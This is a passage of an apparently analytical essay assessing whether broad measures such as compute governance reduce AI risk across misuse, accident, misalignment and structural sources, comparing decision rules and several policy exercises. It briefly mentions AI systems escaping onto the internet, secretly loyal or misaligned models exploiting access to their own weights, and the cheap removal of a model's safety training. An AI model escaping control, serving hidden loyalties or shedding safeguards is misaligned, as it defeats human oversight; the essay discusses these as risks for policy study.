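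Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object more generally, in *Tough enough?*, that the rule judges each option only by the most pessimistic assignment of probabilities, however well the option does under more moderate ones. Suppose a measure averts 3.9 units under misuse and 20 under each of the other three sources. A government that takes every assignment of probabilities seriously would have to reject it in favour of the broad measure, because 3.9 is less than 4. The rule also ranks a narrow measure equal to doing nothing, since both score 0.

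The assumption that all catastrophes would be equally bad matters here too. Suppose that, without any intervention, misalignment would cause 100 units of harm and each of the other sources 30. In the worst case, the broad measure leaves 96 units of harm and the narrow measure against misalignment leaves 80, so someone who wants to make the worst outcome less bad should choose the narrow measure. Caution is a reason to prefer breadth only if the sources threaten roughly similar amounts of harm, which people who expect misalignment to cause extinction but misuse to be survivable don't believe.

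### Judging a measure by regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Under this rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret compares options under the same risk source, so it leaves out harm that would occur whatever the government does. The choice therefore doesn't depend on how bad each source would be without intervention.

One weakness of minimax regret is that its result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the government can choose only between the broad measure and the narrow measure against misuse. If misuse dominates, the broad measure has a regret of 16. If anything else dominates, the narrow measure has a regret of 4, because the broad measure would have averted 4. Minimax regret therefore favours the narrow measure. Then an official adds the narrow measure against accidents to the list. The misuse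 measure's largest regret rises to 20, because the new measure would avert 20 if accidents dominate. The broad measure's largest regret is still 16, so the government switches to it. The new option changed the decision even though the government didn't choose it and learned nothing about the risks.

This is awkward for premise 3 because a broad measure could win or lose depending on how many narrow proposals the officials had thought of, or on whether they listed two versions of a proposal separately. Savage himself lost confidence in this family of rules. In the preface to the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he listed "minimax rules" among "ill-founded frequentistic devices" and wrote that careful study leads almost inexorably to personal probabilities. A government that followed him would commit to its best estimates and return to the expected-value sum.

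Regret does reflect a real feature of public decisions, since officials have to defend their choices afterwards to critics who compare what they did with what they could have done. But that is a concern about blame. If AI causes a catastrophe that no available policy could have prevented, nobody has a choice to regret, despite the harm.

### Robust decision making and results that are good enough

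Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making for cases in which nobody can defend a single forecast. Analysts who use it look for strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Disputes about AI risk fit all three parts of the definition.

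Analysts build a computer model that can generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. They propose a strategy and have the computer search for futures in which it fails. They revise the strategy, or the set of scenarios, and search again. They aim to find a near-term action that people with different expectations and values can all accept.

In an early application to climate policy, described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combination was not always best, but it came out ahead when climate change was at least moderately likely to do great damage and the economy was at least moderately likely to depart from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale.

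Lempert and colleagues recommend a similar test, which is to ask how much the probabilities behind a conclusion would have to change to overturn it. In the worked example, the narrow measure against misuse loses its advantage over the broad one if the probability of misuse drops from 0.25 to below 0.2. That is a small change, so a government shouldn't be confident in that measure. But some other source must then have a probability above 0.25, and the narrow measure against that source has the highest expected value. The test therefore casts doubt on every narrow measure, but the broad one is never the best in expectation.

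The method also favours strategies that change as evidence arrives. Suppose the government spends half its budget on the broad measure now and the other half on the right narrow measure after learning which source dominates. It averts 2 + 10 = 12 units under every source, far more than any option in the table. But most of that gain comes from learning, and spending the first half on the four-way split instead would avert 12.5. A broad measure deserves credit for adaptability only if it is easier to reverse than the alternatives or helps the government find out which source dominates.

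Few people object to using this method to explore a problem, but it is less clear that it can settle a choice. Lempert and other developers of the method have written that it "does not determine the best strategy" but identifies the trade-offs that decision-makers should consider. Concluding in favour of breadth also requires a rule for choosing among the options.

Robust satisficing is such a rule. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, explain it as deciding what outcome would be "good enough" and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Which measure the rule favors depends on the threshold the government sets. If averting 4 units is good enough, the broad measure succeeds under all four sources and a narrow measure under one. If the government requires 5, the broad measure never succeeds, while a narrow measure still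 succeeds under one.

The rule can also count probability assignments instead of sources. If every possible assignment to the four sources gets equal weight, a given source has a probability of at least 0.2 in about 51% of them. So with a threshold of 4 expected units, the broad measure is satisfactory under all assignments and each narrow measure under about 51%. With a threshold of 5, the broad measure is satisfactory under none and each narrow measure under about 42%.

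One objection to this counting is that it brings back the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid. To say that an option does well under "more" assignments, one has to measure how many there are, and that measure behaves like a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a serious problem. Averaging all the assignments in the example with equal weight gives each source a probability of 0.25, as at the start of the example. With those probabilities, a narrow intervention has the higher expected value.

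Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. The measure is a probability only if exactly one assignment is correct and we don't know which. Some philosophers think that when evidence is poor, no single assignment is correct, even for an ideal reasoner. If so, weighing the assignments isn't the same as guessing which is correct. But the reply doesn't work for a rule that counts sources or scenarios, because only one scenario will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to escape for such a rule.

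The way people divide up the risks makes this worse. If an analyst lists the 2020 survey's three misalignment scenarios alongside misuse, accident and structural risk, a measure that works against all forms of misalignment succeeds in three of the six scenarios. If the analyst counts misalignment as one scenario, the same measure succeeds in one of four, though the risks are the same.

Instead of settling for an option that is good enough, a government could choose the one that is best under the largest number of probability assignments, a rule the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in 1966. In the example, some narrow measure is best under every assignment, so the broad measure would never win. Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's rule to an election in which each voter names one favourite. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If two versions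 of the combined policy are on the ballot, their supporters split 30–30 and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, a version of the combined policy would probably still win. This counts in favour of robust satisficing, which resembles approval voting.

The comparison works only if whether an option is acceptable doesn't depend on the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret-based thresholds that the RAND researchers typically use and prefer a fixed one. They think a fixed threshold also suits catastrophes, which are bad in themselves and not just by comparison with what else might have happened. They are modest about the result because other voting methods might be better than both, and these decision tools are too new for their long-term effects to be known.

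A supporter of premise 3 still has to justify the fixed threshold. The threshold is real if averting 4 units is just enough to prevent a catastrophe from any source and averting more adds nothing. The broad measure then always prevents a catastrophe, while a narrow measure does so a quarter of the time. But expected value also favors the broad measure once the government counts catastrophes prevented instead of units of harm. If the fifth unit is worth as much as the fourth, the threshold isn't real, and it is hard to see why the government should ignore the difference between 5 and 20 units.

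Robust satisficing also doesn't justify choosing a broad measure that another portfolio dominates. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating it as a necessary condition for a good choice, then using other grounds to choose among the options that pass, such as excluding dominated ones. With a threshold of 4, the broad measure and the four-way split both pass, but the split is better whichever risk source is the main one. So the rule supports giving breadth extra weight mainly where the government can't split its effort, can defend a particular minimum, and has good reason to think the broad measure won't backfire.

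Where those conditions hold, the bonus should probably be modest. Mengesha recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies, but still holds that preventive investment dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. He uses the likelihood of failures to argue where additional effort should go, not to replace the calculation.

### Suspicious convergence

All these rules take the figures for harm averted as given. Gregory Lewis, writing about how people choose charities, gives a reason to distrust figures that make one option look good by every measure, a pattern he calls "suspicious convergence". He imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver says the opera is best for that too. That could be true, but it is more likely that Oliver likes opera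 and has found a new argument for it.

His argument is partly statistical. Even when options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on another, the two criteria can have different winners. Fast runners tend to throw well, for example, but elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Chance also plays a part, because many options come close to winning on the first criterion, and one of them will probably beat the winner on the second. A shared winner is less surprising when there are few options or the criteria are closely related.

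Suppose there are ten possible measures and four framings rank them independently. The chance that the same measure comes first in all four rankings is 1 in 1,000. Real framings are related, so the true chance would be higher, but compute governance is still unlikely to be the best response to misuse, accidents, misalignment and structural risk alike.

Supporters of broad measures can reply that a broad measure only has to be fairly good against each source, not the best against any. In the worked example, the broad measure averts 4 units where the right narrow measure averts 20. With ten measures and four independent rankings, the chance that at least one measure is in the top half of all four is slightly better than even. Lewis accepts this weaker kind of claim. He finds it suspicious to call a vegan diet the best for animals, the environment, health and taste at once, but sees much less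 wrong with saying that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, worse on taste, and superior overall.

The reply answers the statistical point but not the problem of bias. Someone who took up compute governance because she worried about misuse has probably thought hard about its effect on misuse. Her estimates for the other three sources may rest on arguments she collected later, and perhaps nobody has checked whether the 4 units under structural risk should be 1 or −6. Lewis warns against dismissing an argument because the person making it is biased, but thinks it reasonable to discount that person's estimates somewhat. In the example, a small discount matters. If the broad measure averts 4 units under misuse but only 2 under each of the others, its expected value is 2.5, half that of a narrow measure.

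Lewis also suggests a more practical check. If animal charities were valuable mainly for their effect on the distant future, he argues, their supporters should favour different charities from the ones they would choose for the animals' sake. They usually recommend the same ones, which suggests that the new reason hasn't influenced their choice. The same check applies to a broad AI measure. Someone who wants compute rules to stop misuse should care most about who can obtain powerful systems, while someone worried about concentrated power should care most about who runs the licensing office and who can overrule it. If an advocate adds the second reason to her case without changing her proposal, she has probably not yet estimated how the proposal would affect the concentration of power.

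## What policy exercises found when they looked for robust measures

Premise 2 is that some interventions reduce risk under several framings. Several groups have looked for such measures, or at least for measures that people with very different expectations can support. Their lists overlap a good deal, mostly on audits, reporting and expertise. Support for compute governance is less consistent. Nobody in these exercises rated measures separately against misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk.

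### How each exercise chose its measures

The most systematic attempt came from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, which appeared in April 2026, recommends twenty policy options for Europe. CFG started with more than forty candidates and asked how each would perform in five scenarios:

- Plateau: progress slows, and models that anyone can download spread widely.
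- Big AI: a few companies dominate the technology.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete over AI, and safety comes second.
- Diplomacy: a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate common rules.
- Takeoff: AI systems fully automate their own research and improve very quickly.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) developed the scenarios in *Advanced AI* by consulting experts, identifying the main factors that could vary and combining them into coherent futures.

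Seven CFG staff members independently rated every candidate's urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3. They also noted the scenarios in which each candidate would be especially valuable or might do harm, and each evaluator chose a top ten. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that inspired confidence and won top-ten votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial, without disqualifying it, if at least three evaluators saw significant downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred.

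This is a weak safeguard against backfire. If an option has a real downside and each of the seven evaluators independently has a one-in-four chance of noticing it, three or more will notice it only about 24% of the time. CFG's report also doesn't mark which of the twenty options were flagged. Each option has a paragraph on its robustness, but these paragraphs describe only how useful the option would be, from "critical" in some scenarios to "less urgent" in others. None mentions a scenario in which the option would do harm, although CFG warns in the introduction that the same intervention can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another.

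The evaluators were also judging their own organisation's ideas. Most of the candidates came from the scenario project and from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Four of the six people who wrote the options report had helped write at least one of those two works. Colleagues who share a research programme probably share some blind spots, so their seven scores are weaker evidence than seven outside reviews. CFG acknowledges that the scores are subjective and only indicative.

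The bigger problem for premise 2 is that the scores measured whether an option improved Europe's position in multiple futures, which it had to do to make the list. Some of the twenty options, such as unified capital markets and a tax system that can survive automation, have little direct connection to catastrophe. An option that is robust in this sense may help Europe's economy in every scenario without making an AI catastrophe much less likely.

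Another group looked for agreement between people instead of scoring options. In April 2025, a team of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically once AI systems automate AI research. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop that July, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and both sides revised it until they were satisfied. Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025.

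The two sides still disagree sharply about the longer term. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years. A measure that both sides support therefore makes sense under very different forecasts. But the text includes only what every author accepts, so a measure's absence doesn't show that anyone thinks it harmful. The authors also didn't estimate how much harm any measure would prevent, so they established endorsement but not benefit.

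The writer Benjamin Todd used a test much closer to premise 2 in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026). He looked for interventions that "help (or are at least roughly neutral) according to many perspectives", then chose the most neglected ones relative to their upside. His list covers several risk sources because he is most concerned about loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics. He applied the test informally, by looking for points of agreement among the people he most respects in the field. He published no ratings, so readers can't check which perspectives he thinks each measure serves. He also warns that every intervention "could easily make things worse rather than better".

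Narrow measures can also pass Todd's test. For example, he wants better ways to detect whether an AI system is secretly loyal to one person. These would help prevent a seizure of power but do little about ordinary accidents, and they pass because they are neutral towards other risks. His eleven priorities are therefore partly a portfolio of specialised measures.

An older survey is the only one of these exercises with numerical results for each type of risk. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts in August 2024 about 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take, and 76 completed the survey. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks taken from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias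 and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

The ratings describe a best case, because respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Uuk and colleagues also caution that experts who called a measure effective did not necessarily want governments to adopt it, since the survey largely left out costs.

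### What the lists share

The Asterisk text recommends that developers disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors test models during and after training, and that governments hire people who understand the technology. It also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. It records agreement that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. It supports research on alignment and on ways to control AI systems that might be misaligned, and it argues that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

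The table compares these measures with the other lists. The last column shows the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out because experts rated them highly for every risk and often chose them for their top ten.

| Measure | CFG | Asterisk text | Todd | Uuk and colleagues, top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits or tests | As one use of secure data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
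| Reporting by developers | Through the EU's code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, for incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the survey |
| Safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watching for secret rapid progress | No separate option | Yes | Yes | Not in the survey |
| Limits on AI systems or their development | No | No control of critical systems | Red lines and a possible slowdown | Risk thresholds and filters |
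| Tracking or controlling compute | Verification hardware | No | Tracking and an off-switch | No |
| Building more compute | Yes | No | For middle powers and safety work | Not in the survey |

The overlap is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations. Uuk and colleagues took their measures from the policy literature and refined the list with AI safety experts, CFG supplemented its longlist from similar literature, and Todd drew on people he respects. An idea popular in this community could appear on every list even if no one had tested it.

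Agreement on a measure can also hide disagreement about how valuable it is. Both sides of the Asterisk text support alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is helpful but expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects. The *AI 2027* team thinks alignment is essential because it expects those other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The two sides could easily disagree about how much to spend on the research.

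### Where compute appears

Four of CFG's options mainly concern compute or chips, but only one closely resembles the compute governance in premise 4. CFG considers special compute zones the most urgent of the four. In these zones, developers could get fast permits for data centres and power supplies. Former coal plants would be good sites because they already have strong grid connections. CFG puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% and notes that permits can take more than 48 months.

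CFG considers the zones critical in Arms Race and Takeoff, where it expects domestic compute to become a strategic necessity. It calls them essential in Big AI as an alternative to foreign cloud companies, important in Diplomacy as a place to verify agreements, and valuable in Plateau for putting AI to use efficiently. These are nearly all benefits of having more compute. Critics might object that the zones help another competitor join the race, or that more compute brings dangerous, misaligned systems sooner. CFG addresses neither objection in its assessment of the zones, so an option that looks robust in all five scenarios could still backfire if the main danger is racing or misalignment.

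Technical infrastructure for verification is the option closest to compute governance. It would include hardware that shows where developers train and run models, logs that reveal tampering, and methods for assessing a model without exposing its design. CFG considers it essential in the Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios, because rivals could use it to check each other's promises. It would matter in Takeoff because hardware records could still be objective when people can no longer evaluate the systems. CFG sees moderate value for it in Big AI, where it could help enforce competition rules, and less immediate demand in Plateau.

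This supports premise 4 better, since the same records could help a government notice a dangerous training run and help two states avoid a race. But the technology needs sustained research before anyone can use it, and CFG says success depends on both the United States and China taking part.

One of CFG's other two options is high-security data centres, which would protect sensitive models from theft and could host audits of American and Chinese systems. The other would prepare Europe to restrict access to its chipmaking technology if another power threatened its chip supply. Restricting access is a way to control compute, but the purpose of this option is to give Europe bargaining power.

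The Asterisk text contains no compute controls. It proposes getting information from companies, auditors and whistleblowers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy proposals emphasise resilience. Todd, by contrast, wants compute tracking so that nobody can secretly start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He also wants an off-switch. If an AI system escaped onto the internet today, nobody could track all the compute it might be using or quickly turn it off, but he says engineers could design chips that allow both.

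Tracking fits Todd's test more easily than the off-switch does. A person who fears concentrated power would want to know who could use the switch, and against whom. Todd warns against letting any company, government or AI system gain unchecked control, but he doesn't explain who would hold the switch. Until someone settles that, it is hard to call the off-switch roughly neutral for someone with that fear.

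In the 2024 survey, the closest measure was pre-registration of large training runs, in which a developer tells a government in advance about a run's compute, data and safety plans. It did not make the top eight. Some respondents thought it would prevent surprises, but others doubted that it would reduce risk unless the government also had powers to intervene. Several said that bias and damage to democracy have little to do with the size of a training run, and a couple thought registration was more relevant to existential risks or "lab accidents". The survey didn't ask about those risks, so it may understate how useful registration would be against a catastrophe. One respondent worried that a "licence to compute" could be abused.

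Compute controls therefore appear among the recommendations in two of the four exercises, and the case for them is clearest where they provide information.

### Why information attracts more agreement than restriction

Most of the measures that recur across the lists provide information about AI systems or their developers. This may be because people with different worries can all use information, while a restriction is more likely to threaten something one of them values. As a rough check, the table shows the lowest and highest share of experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues who agreed that each of the top eight measures would be effective, across the four risks.

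| Measure | Agreement | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Information |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | Information |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Information |
| Outside review of a company's tests | 63–83% | Information |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% | Information |
| Risk committees and similar company structures | 59–79% | Internal oversight |
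| Risk thresholds that halt development or release | 51–78% | Restriction |
| Filters on what users ask and models answer | 51–84% | Restriction |

At least 62% of experts agreed on every information measure, even for the risk where it scored lowest. For both restrictions, the lowest score was 51%. With 76 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, and the experts were not a random sample, so the difference is only suggestive. Both restrictions also scored well on at least one risk, which suggests that experts had more doubts about the range of risks the restrictions would address than about how effective they could be.

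The respondents' comments help explain this. A filter needs a definition of what to block, which is feasible for malware or the genetic sequence of a virus but much harder for discrimination or damage to democracy. Several experts had the same doubt about thresholds. An incident report can describe a harm that nobody defined in advance, although some respondents noted that deciding which incidents developers should report can be difficult.

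The pattern has exceptions. Both sides of the Asterisk text accept a ban on AI control of critical systems, which is a real restriction. Their agreement covers current systems, however, and the *AI 2027* team might support handing over important responsibilities once an AI system has been rigorously shown to be safe enough. Todd's list includes red lines that would trigger an emergency response. Information measures also impose obligations, since an audit is of little use if the developer can refuse access.

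Part of the pattern comes from how people made the lists. CFG says it favoured tractable options over politically challenging ones, which would exclude many restrictions even if they were robust. The joint authors needed unanimity. Todd deliberately avoided plans that rest on contested positions, such as an indefinite pause or a single national AI project. He does want governments to prepare for an international slowdown, perhaps of a year, by working out how it would operate and how countries would verify it. Many people who would oppose a slowdown today could accept the preparation, but some would object because it would make a slowdown more likely.

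Vague wording makes agreement easier too. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: conditions in which people retain meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between competing powers to create those conditions. People with very different views could accept both and still disagree about whether to track chips at all. "Transparency" is more specific, but it leaves open what developers must disclose and whether the public or only a regulator would see it.

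Information reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, audits and reports reveal the dominant source in 80% of cases, and in a quarter of those the government adopts the right narrow measure, which averts 20 units of harm. Whichever source dominates, the information then averts an average of 0.8 × 0.25 × 20 = 4 units, the same as the broad measure. If the government acts in half of those cases, the average rises to 8 units.

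These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of collecting the information, but they show how information can be a broad measure in the sense of premise 2. They also show that its value may depend on restrictions that people haven't yet agreed to. The survey misses this problem because it assumes a competent regulator, which would act on what it learned.

### Different futures and different sources of risk

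A measure that works in many scenarios of AI progress may still address only one source of risk. One example is CFG's proposal to fund research on making models harder to misuse. CFG rates this research as critical in Plateau, essential in Arms Race, highly valuable in Takeoff, helpful for cooperation in Diplomacy and less urgent in Big AI. The research has some value in every scenario because misuse is possible in all of them, but it mainly targets misuse, so it is a narrow measure in the terms of premise 2.

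An emergency plan to slow AI research might be useful only in a takeoff, but then it could give people time to find a misaligned system, fix an unreliable one and stop a company from seizing power.

A scenario test can hide the harm a measure sometimes does. Suppose misuse and structural risk are equally likely to dominate in each of the five scenarios. A measure averts 20 units of harm if misuse dominates and causes 6 if structural risk does, so it averts an average of (20 − 6) / 2 = 7 units in every scenario. An evaluator who compared only these averages would judge it perfectly robust, even though it does harm whenever structural risk dominates.

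The two kinds of robustness overlap somewhat, because different dangers are prominent in different scenarios. CFG emphasises misuse of freely available models in Plateau, concentrated power in Big AI, neglected safety in Arms Race and the difficulty of human oversight in Takeoff. An option that helps in all four has at least been judged against a variety of problems. But a scenario doesn't determine the source of a catastrophe. A catastrophe in Takeoff could come from a misaligned system or from a company that uses an obedient one to take control of a country.

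The 2024 survey has a similar limitation, because its four categories mostly describe what gets harmed instead of what causes the harm. A power grid could fail because of a hacker's attack, an AI system's mistake or sabotage by a misaligned system. An incident-reporting rule might help in all three cases, while identity checks on customers would do little about the last two. Respondents could still give both measures the same rating for "disruption of critical sectors". The survey had no separate category for misalignment, races or concentrated power.

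To test premise 2 directly, evaluators would estimate each measure's effect separately for misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk, and record any harm as a negative number. For each risk, the evaluators should include people who consider it the dominant one, since they are the most likely to notice how a measure could make it worse.

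## What each view of the risk asks of compute governance

Premise 4 is that compute governance is broad, but the term covers many different measures. Sastry and colleagues describe twelve, including an international register of chips, limits on how chips connect to one another, and a research project shared by rival states. A rule that only gathers information and a rule that forbids large training runs could easily have opposite effects on the same danger. A fair test of the premise is therefore to assess separately how each measure would affect misuse, accidents, misalignment and structural risk.

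### Why compute is a convenient point of control

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in a data centre that can be as large as several football fields and needs a great deal of power and cooling. Most of these buildings are easy to find on satellite images, although a determined state could put one underground. The images don't show which models run inside, so a regulator would still need information from the owner.

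Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. No one can do this with a published algorithm, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory. A law can therefore set a numerical limit on it, which would be hard to do for a research team's skill.

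Finally, the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The market figure is old, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes a handful of factories that produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties can support three capacities: seeing who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influencing which systems get built, when and by whom (allocation), and responding when someone breaks the rules (enforcement). All three matter most during development. Once a model exists, a thief can copy it and run it on a small amount of compute, so a regulator who controls only the use of AI can't expect to find every copy.

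The four properties make it possible for governments to act on compute, but they don't show whether doing so would reduce any particular risk. A government could use the same register of chips to find a reckless developer or to keep political opponents from using AI. Any argument that compute governance helps against several risks therefore has to rest on what specific measures do.

### Reporting large training runs

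Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator before any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, and requires cloud companies to report customers who rent that much compute. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used the same threshold. The law covers a few AI developers and cloud companies, and doesn't forbid anything.

People who worry about misalignment have the most to gain, because the rule applies before a dangerous system exists. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if only its developer uses it, and that it may have easier access inside the company to private code and to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A rule that applied only to released models would not cover this case. Advance notice gives inspectors time to arrange tests, but the tests reduce risk only if someone can stop the run when the results are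 bad.

The rule is less useful against misuse. It identifies the developers whose models criminals would most want, so the regulator can examine their safeguards. If investigators traced an attack to a particular model, the cloud company could also shut it down and help find out who was running it. But a criminal who downloads a finished model never triggers the rule. In 2023, researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which it complied with most harmful requests. Someone who thought misuse was the dominant source of risk would want a much lower threshold for models with dangerous specialities. The 2023 order set one for models trained on biological sequences, at $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of the general figure.

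The size of a training run is a poor guide to the risk of accidents. The agent that burned out a power line in DeepMind's example was dangerous because of where the operator had installed it and what information it lacked, and it needn't have been a large model. To prevent accidents, a regulator would mainly want to know which hospitals, power grids and banks rely on AI systems, and a report on training compute doesn't include that information.

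The rule could either reduce or increase structural risk. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength put political pressure on the United States to build more missiles. Sastry and colleagues think that secrecy about large compute investments could similarly lead rivals to expect the worst, and that verified reports could calm them. But they also cite research suggesting that transparency sometimes intensifies a race, as it might if a leading country learned that its rival was only a few months behind. The regulator's files would also attract spies, and its staff might later move to a competitor. Any leak could help trailing companies or countries catch up, adding to the competitive pressure the rule was meant to reduce.

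### Capping training compute

A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. A government could enforce it by law or through the hardware. In one design that Sastry and colleagues describe, chips exchange data at full speed within a pre-authorised group but only slowly with chips outside it, so nobody can connect enough of them to train a large model efficiently. In another, several parties must approve a large run cryptographically before it can start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues stress that both ideas are speculative.

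Who a compute limit affects depends on its design. A legal cap of $10^{26}$ operations per training run would affect only organisations that can afford a run that large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably passed that figure, so the cap would restrict today's leaders. A limit built into the hardware would apply to everyone who bought the modified chips, including customers who never intended to train a large model.

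The cap addresses misalignment more directly than anything else. If more capable systems are more likely to escape control and nobody knows how to make them safe, not training them prevents the harm. But capabilities could keep rising below the cap if developers put their effort into better algorithms. Sastry and colleagues accept that scrutiny of large runs could encourage this, but note that developers already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms.

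A cap also limits how much more helpful general-purpose models can become to an attacker. But existing models and small specialised ones remain available, and defenders lose the stronger models they might have used to find security holes first. A cap probably reduces misuse overall if attackers would gain more than defenders from the next generation of models, but that is uncertain.

Compute governance has little effect on accidents. Systems already used in factories and power grids would keep failing at the same rate. Delaying the next generation of systems would give engineers more time, but it might also postpone improvements in reliability.

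Whether the cap reduces structural risk depends on which countries accept it. If all the leading countries agree, they have less reason to race towards larger models. If only one does, the lead may pass to a less cautious developer. A cap can also help smaller developers catch up with the leaders, but it gives a great deal of power to any official who can grant exemptions. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a cruder alternative, a limit on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. They expect it to raise prices, which would most hurt those who already struggle to afford compute.

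### Spreading compute among more actors

Redistribution can mean giving some countries or groups more compute, or making it harder for others to obtain, as export controls do. Sastry and colleagues call these "positive" and "negative" redistribution. The positive version tested here is a programme that reserves part of a country's computing capacity for universities, small companies and developers in poorer countries, and subsidises the price. The programme applies based on eligibility rather than the size of a training run, and it covers those who have too little compute.

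Distributing compute more widely makes the most sense to someone who worries about concentrated power, because the recipients become less dependent on a few large companies. But structural risk also includes races, which wider distribution can make worse, since a country with new data centres may become another competitor. Sastry and colleagues mention the argument that responsible use becomes harder to agree on as more states acquire large amounts of compute.

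The measure could backfire if misuse is the main danger, since some recipients may have bad intentions or weak security. A government might therefore prefer to send compute only to countries with strong institutions, but Sastry and colleagues recognise that this would exclude many of the poorer countries the programme was supposed to help. They also describe a version in which the government would reduce misuse by subsidising protective applications, such as cyberdefence and biosecurity, so that defences arrive before the technologies they protect against.

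The subsidy's effect on accidents and misalignment depends on its conditions. Academics could use the compute to test commercial systems or to study alignment, which is expensive on large models. Without conditions, they could also use it to build more capable systems, with less experience and fewer precautions than a large company. Sastry and colleagues expect most academic and non-profit users to act responsibly, but want oversight because poorly supervised funding has supported dangerous research in other fields.

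The table summarises these assessments, which are reasoned judgements, not data. They assume that a competent agency runs each measure as described above.

| | Reporting large runs | Capping training compute | Spreading compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Leading developers and cloud companies | Anyone able to exceed the limit | Universities, small companies, poorer countries |
| What triggers it | A planned run above the threshold | An attempted run above the limit | Eligibility for support |
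| Misuse | Helps a little | Probably helps against future general models | Backfires without screening; helps if aimed at defence |
| Accident | Does almost nothing | Does almost nothing | Depends on the conditions |
| Misalignment | Helps if someone can stop a run | Helps most | Depends on the conditions |
| Structural risk | Helps, or backfires if information leaks | Helps if rivals join; may backfire if they don't | Helps against concentrated power; may worsen races |

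None of the measures helps under all four framings. Reporting comes closest to the standard in premise 2, because its likely harms are modest and good security can reduce them. The accident row is the weakest because compute measures what went into a model, while many accidents depend on where people install it and how carefully they supervise it. Someone who believes ordinary accidents are the dominant source of risk therefore has little reason to favour any of these measures.

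A supporter of premise 4 could reply that a government can combine them, for example by requiring everyone who receives subsidised compute to report what they do with it. The combination may well be broader than its parts, but it is then a portfolio, and the worked example showed that a government can also assemble a portfolio from narrow measures unrelated to compute. The compute portfolio is better only if its parts share costs. Barnett gives a reason to think they do, since a state that wants to steer or slow AI development needs largely the same infrastructure as one that wants to halt it. Once inspectors know where the chips are and can check how they are being used, each further rule is cheaper to add.

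### Two proposals that start from one danger

Governments could use that infrastructure for very different ends. The differences are clearest in proposals whose authors have already decided which problem matters most.

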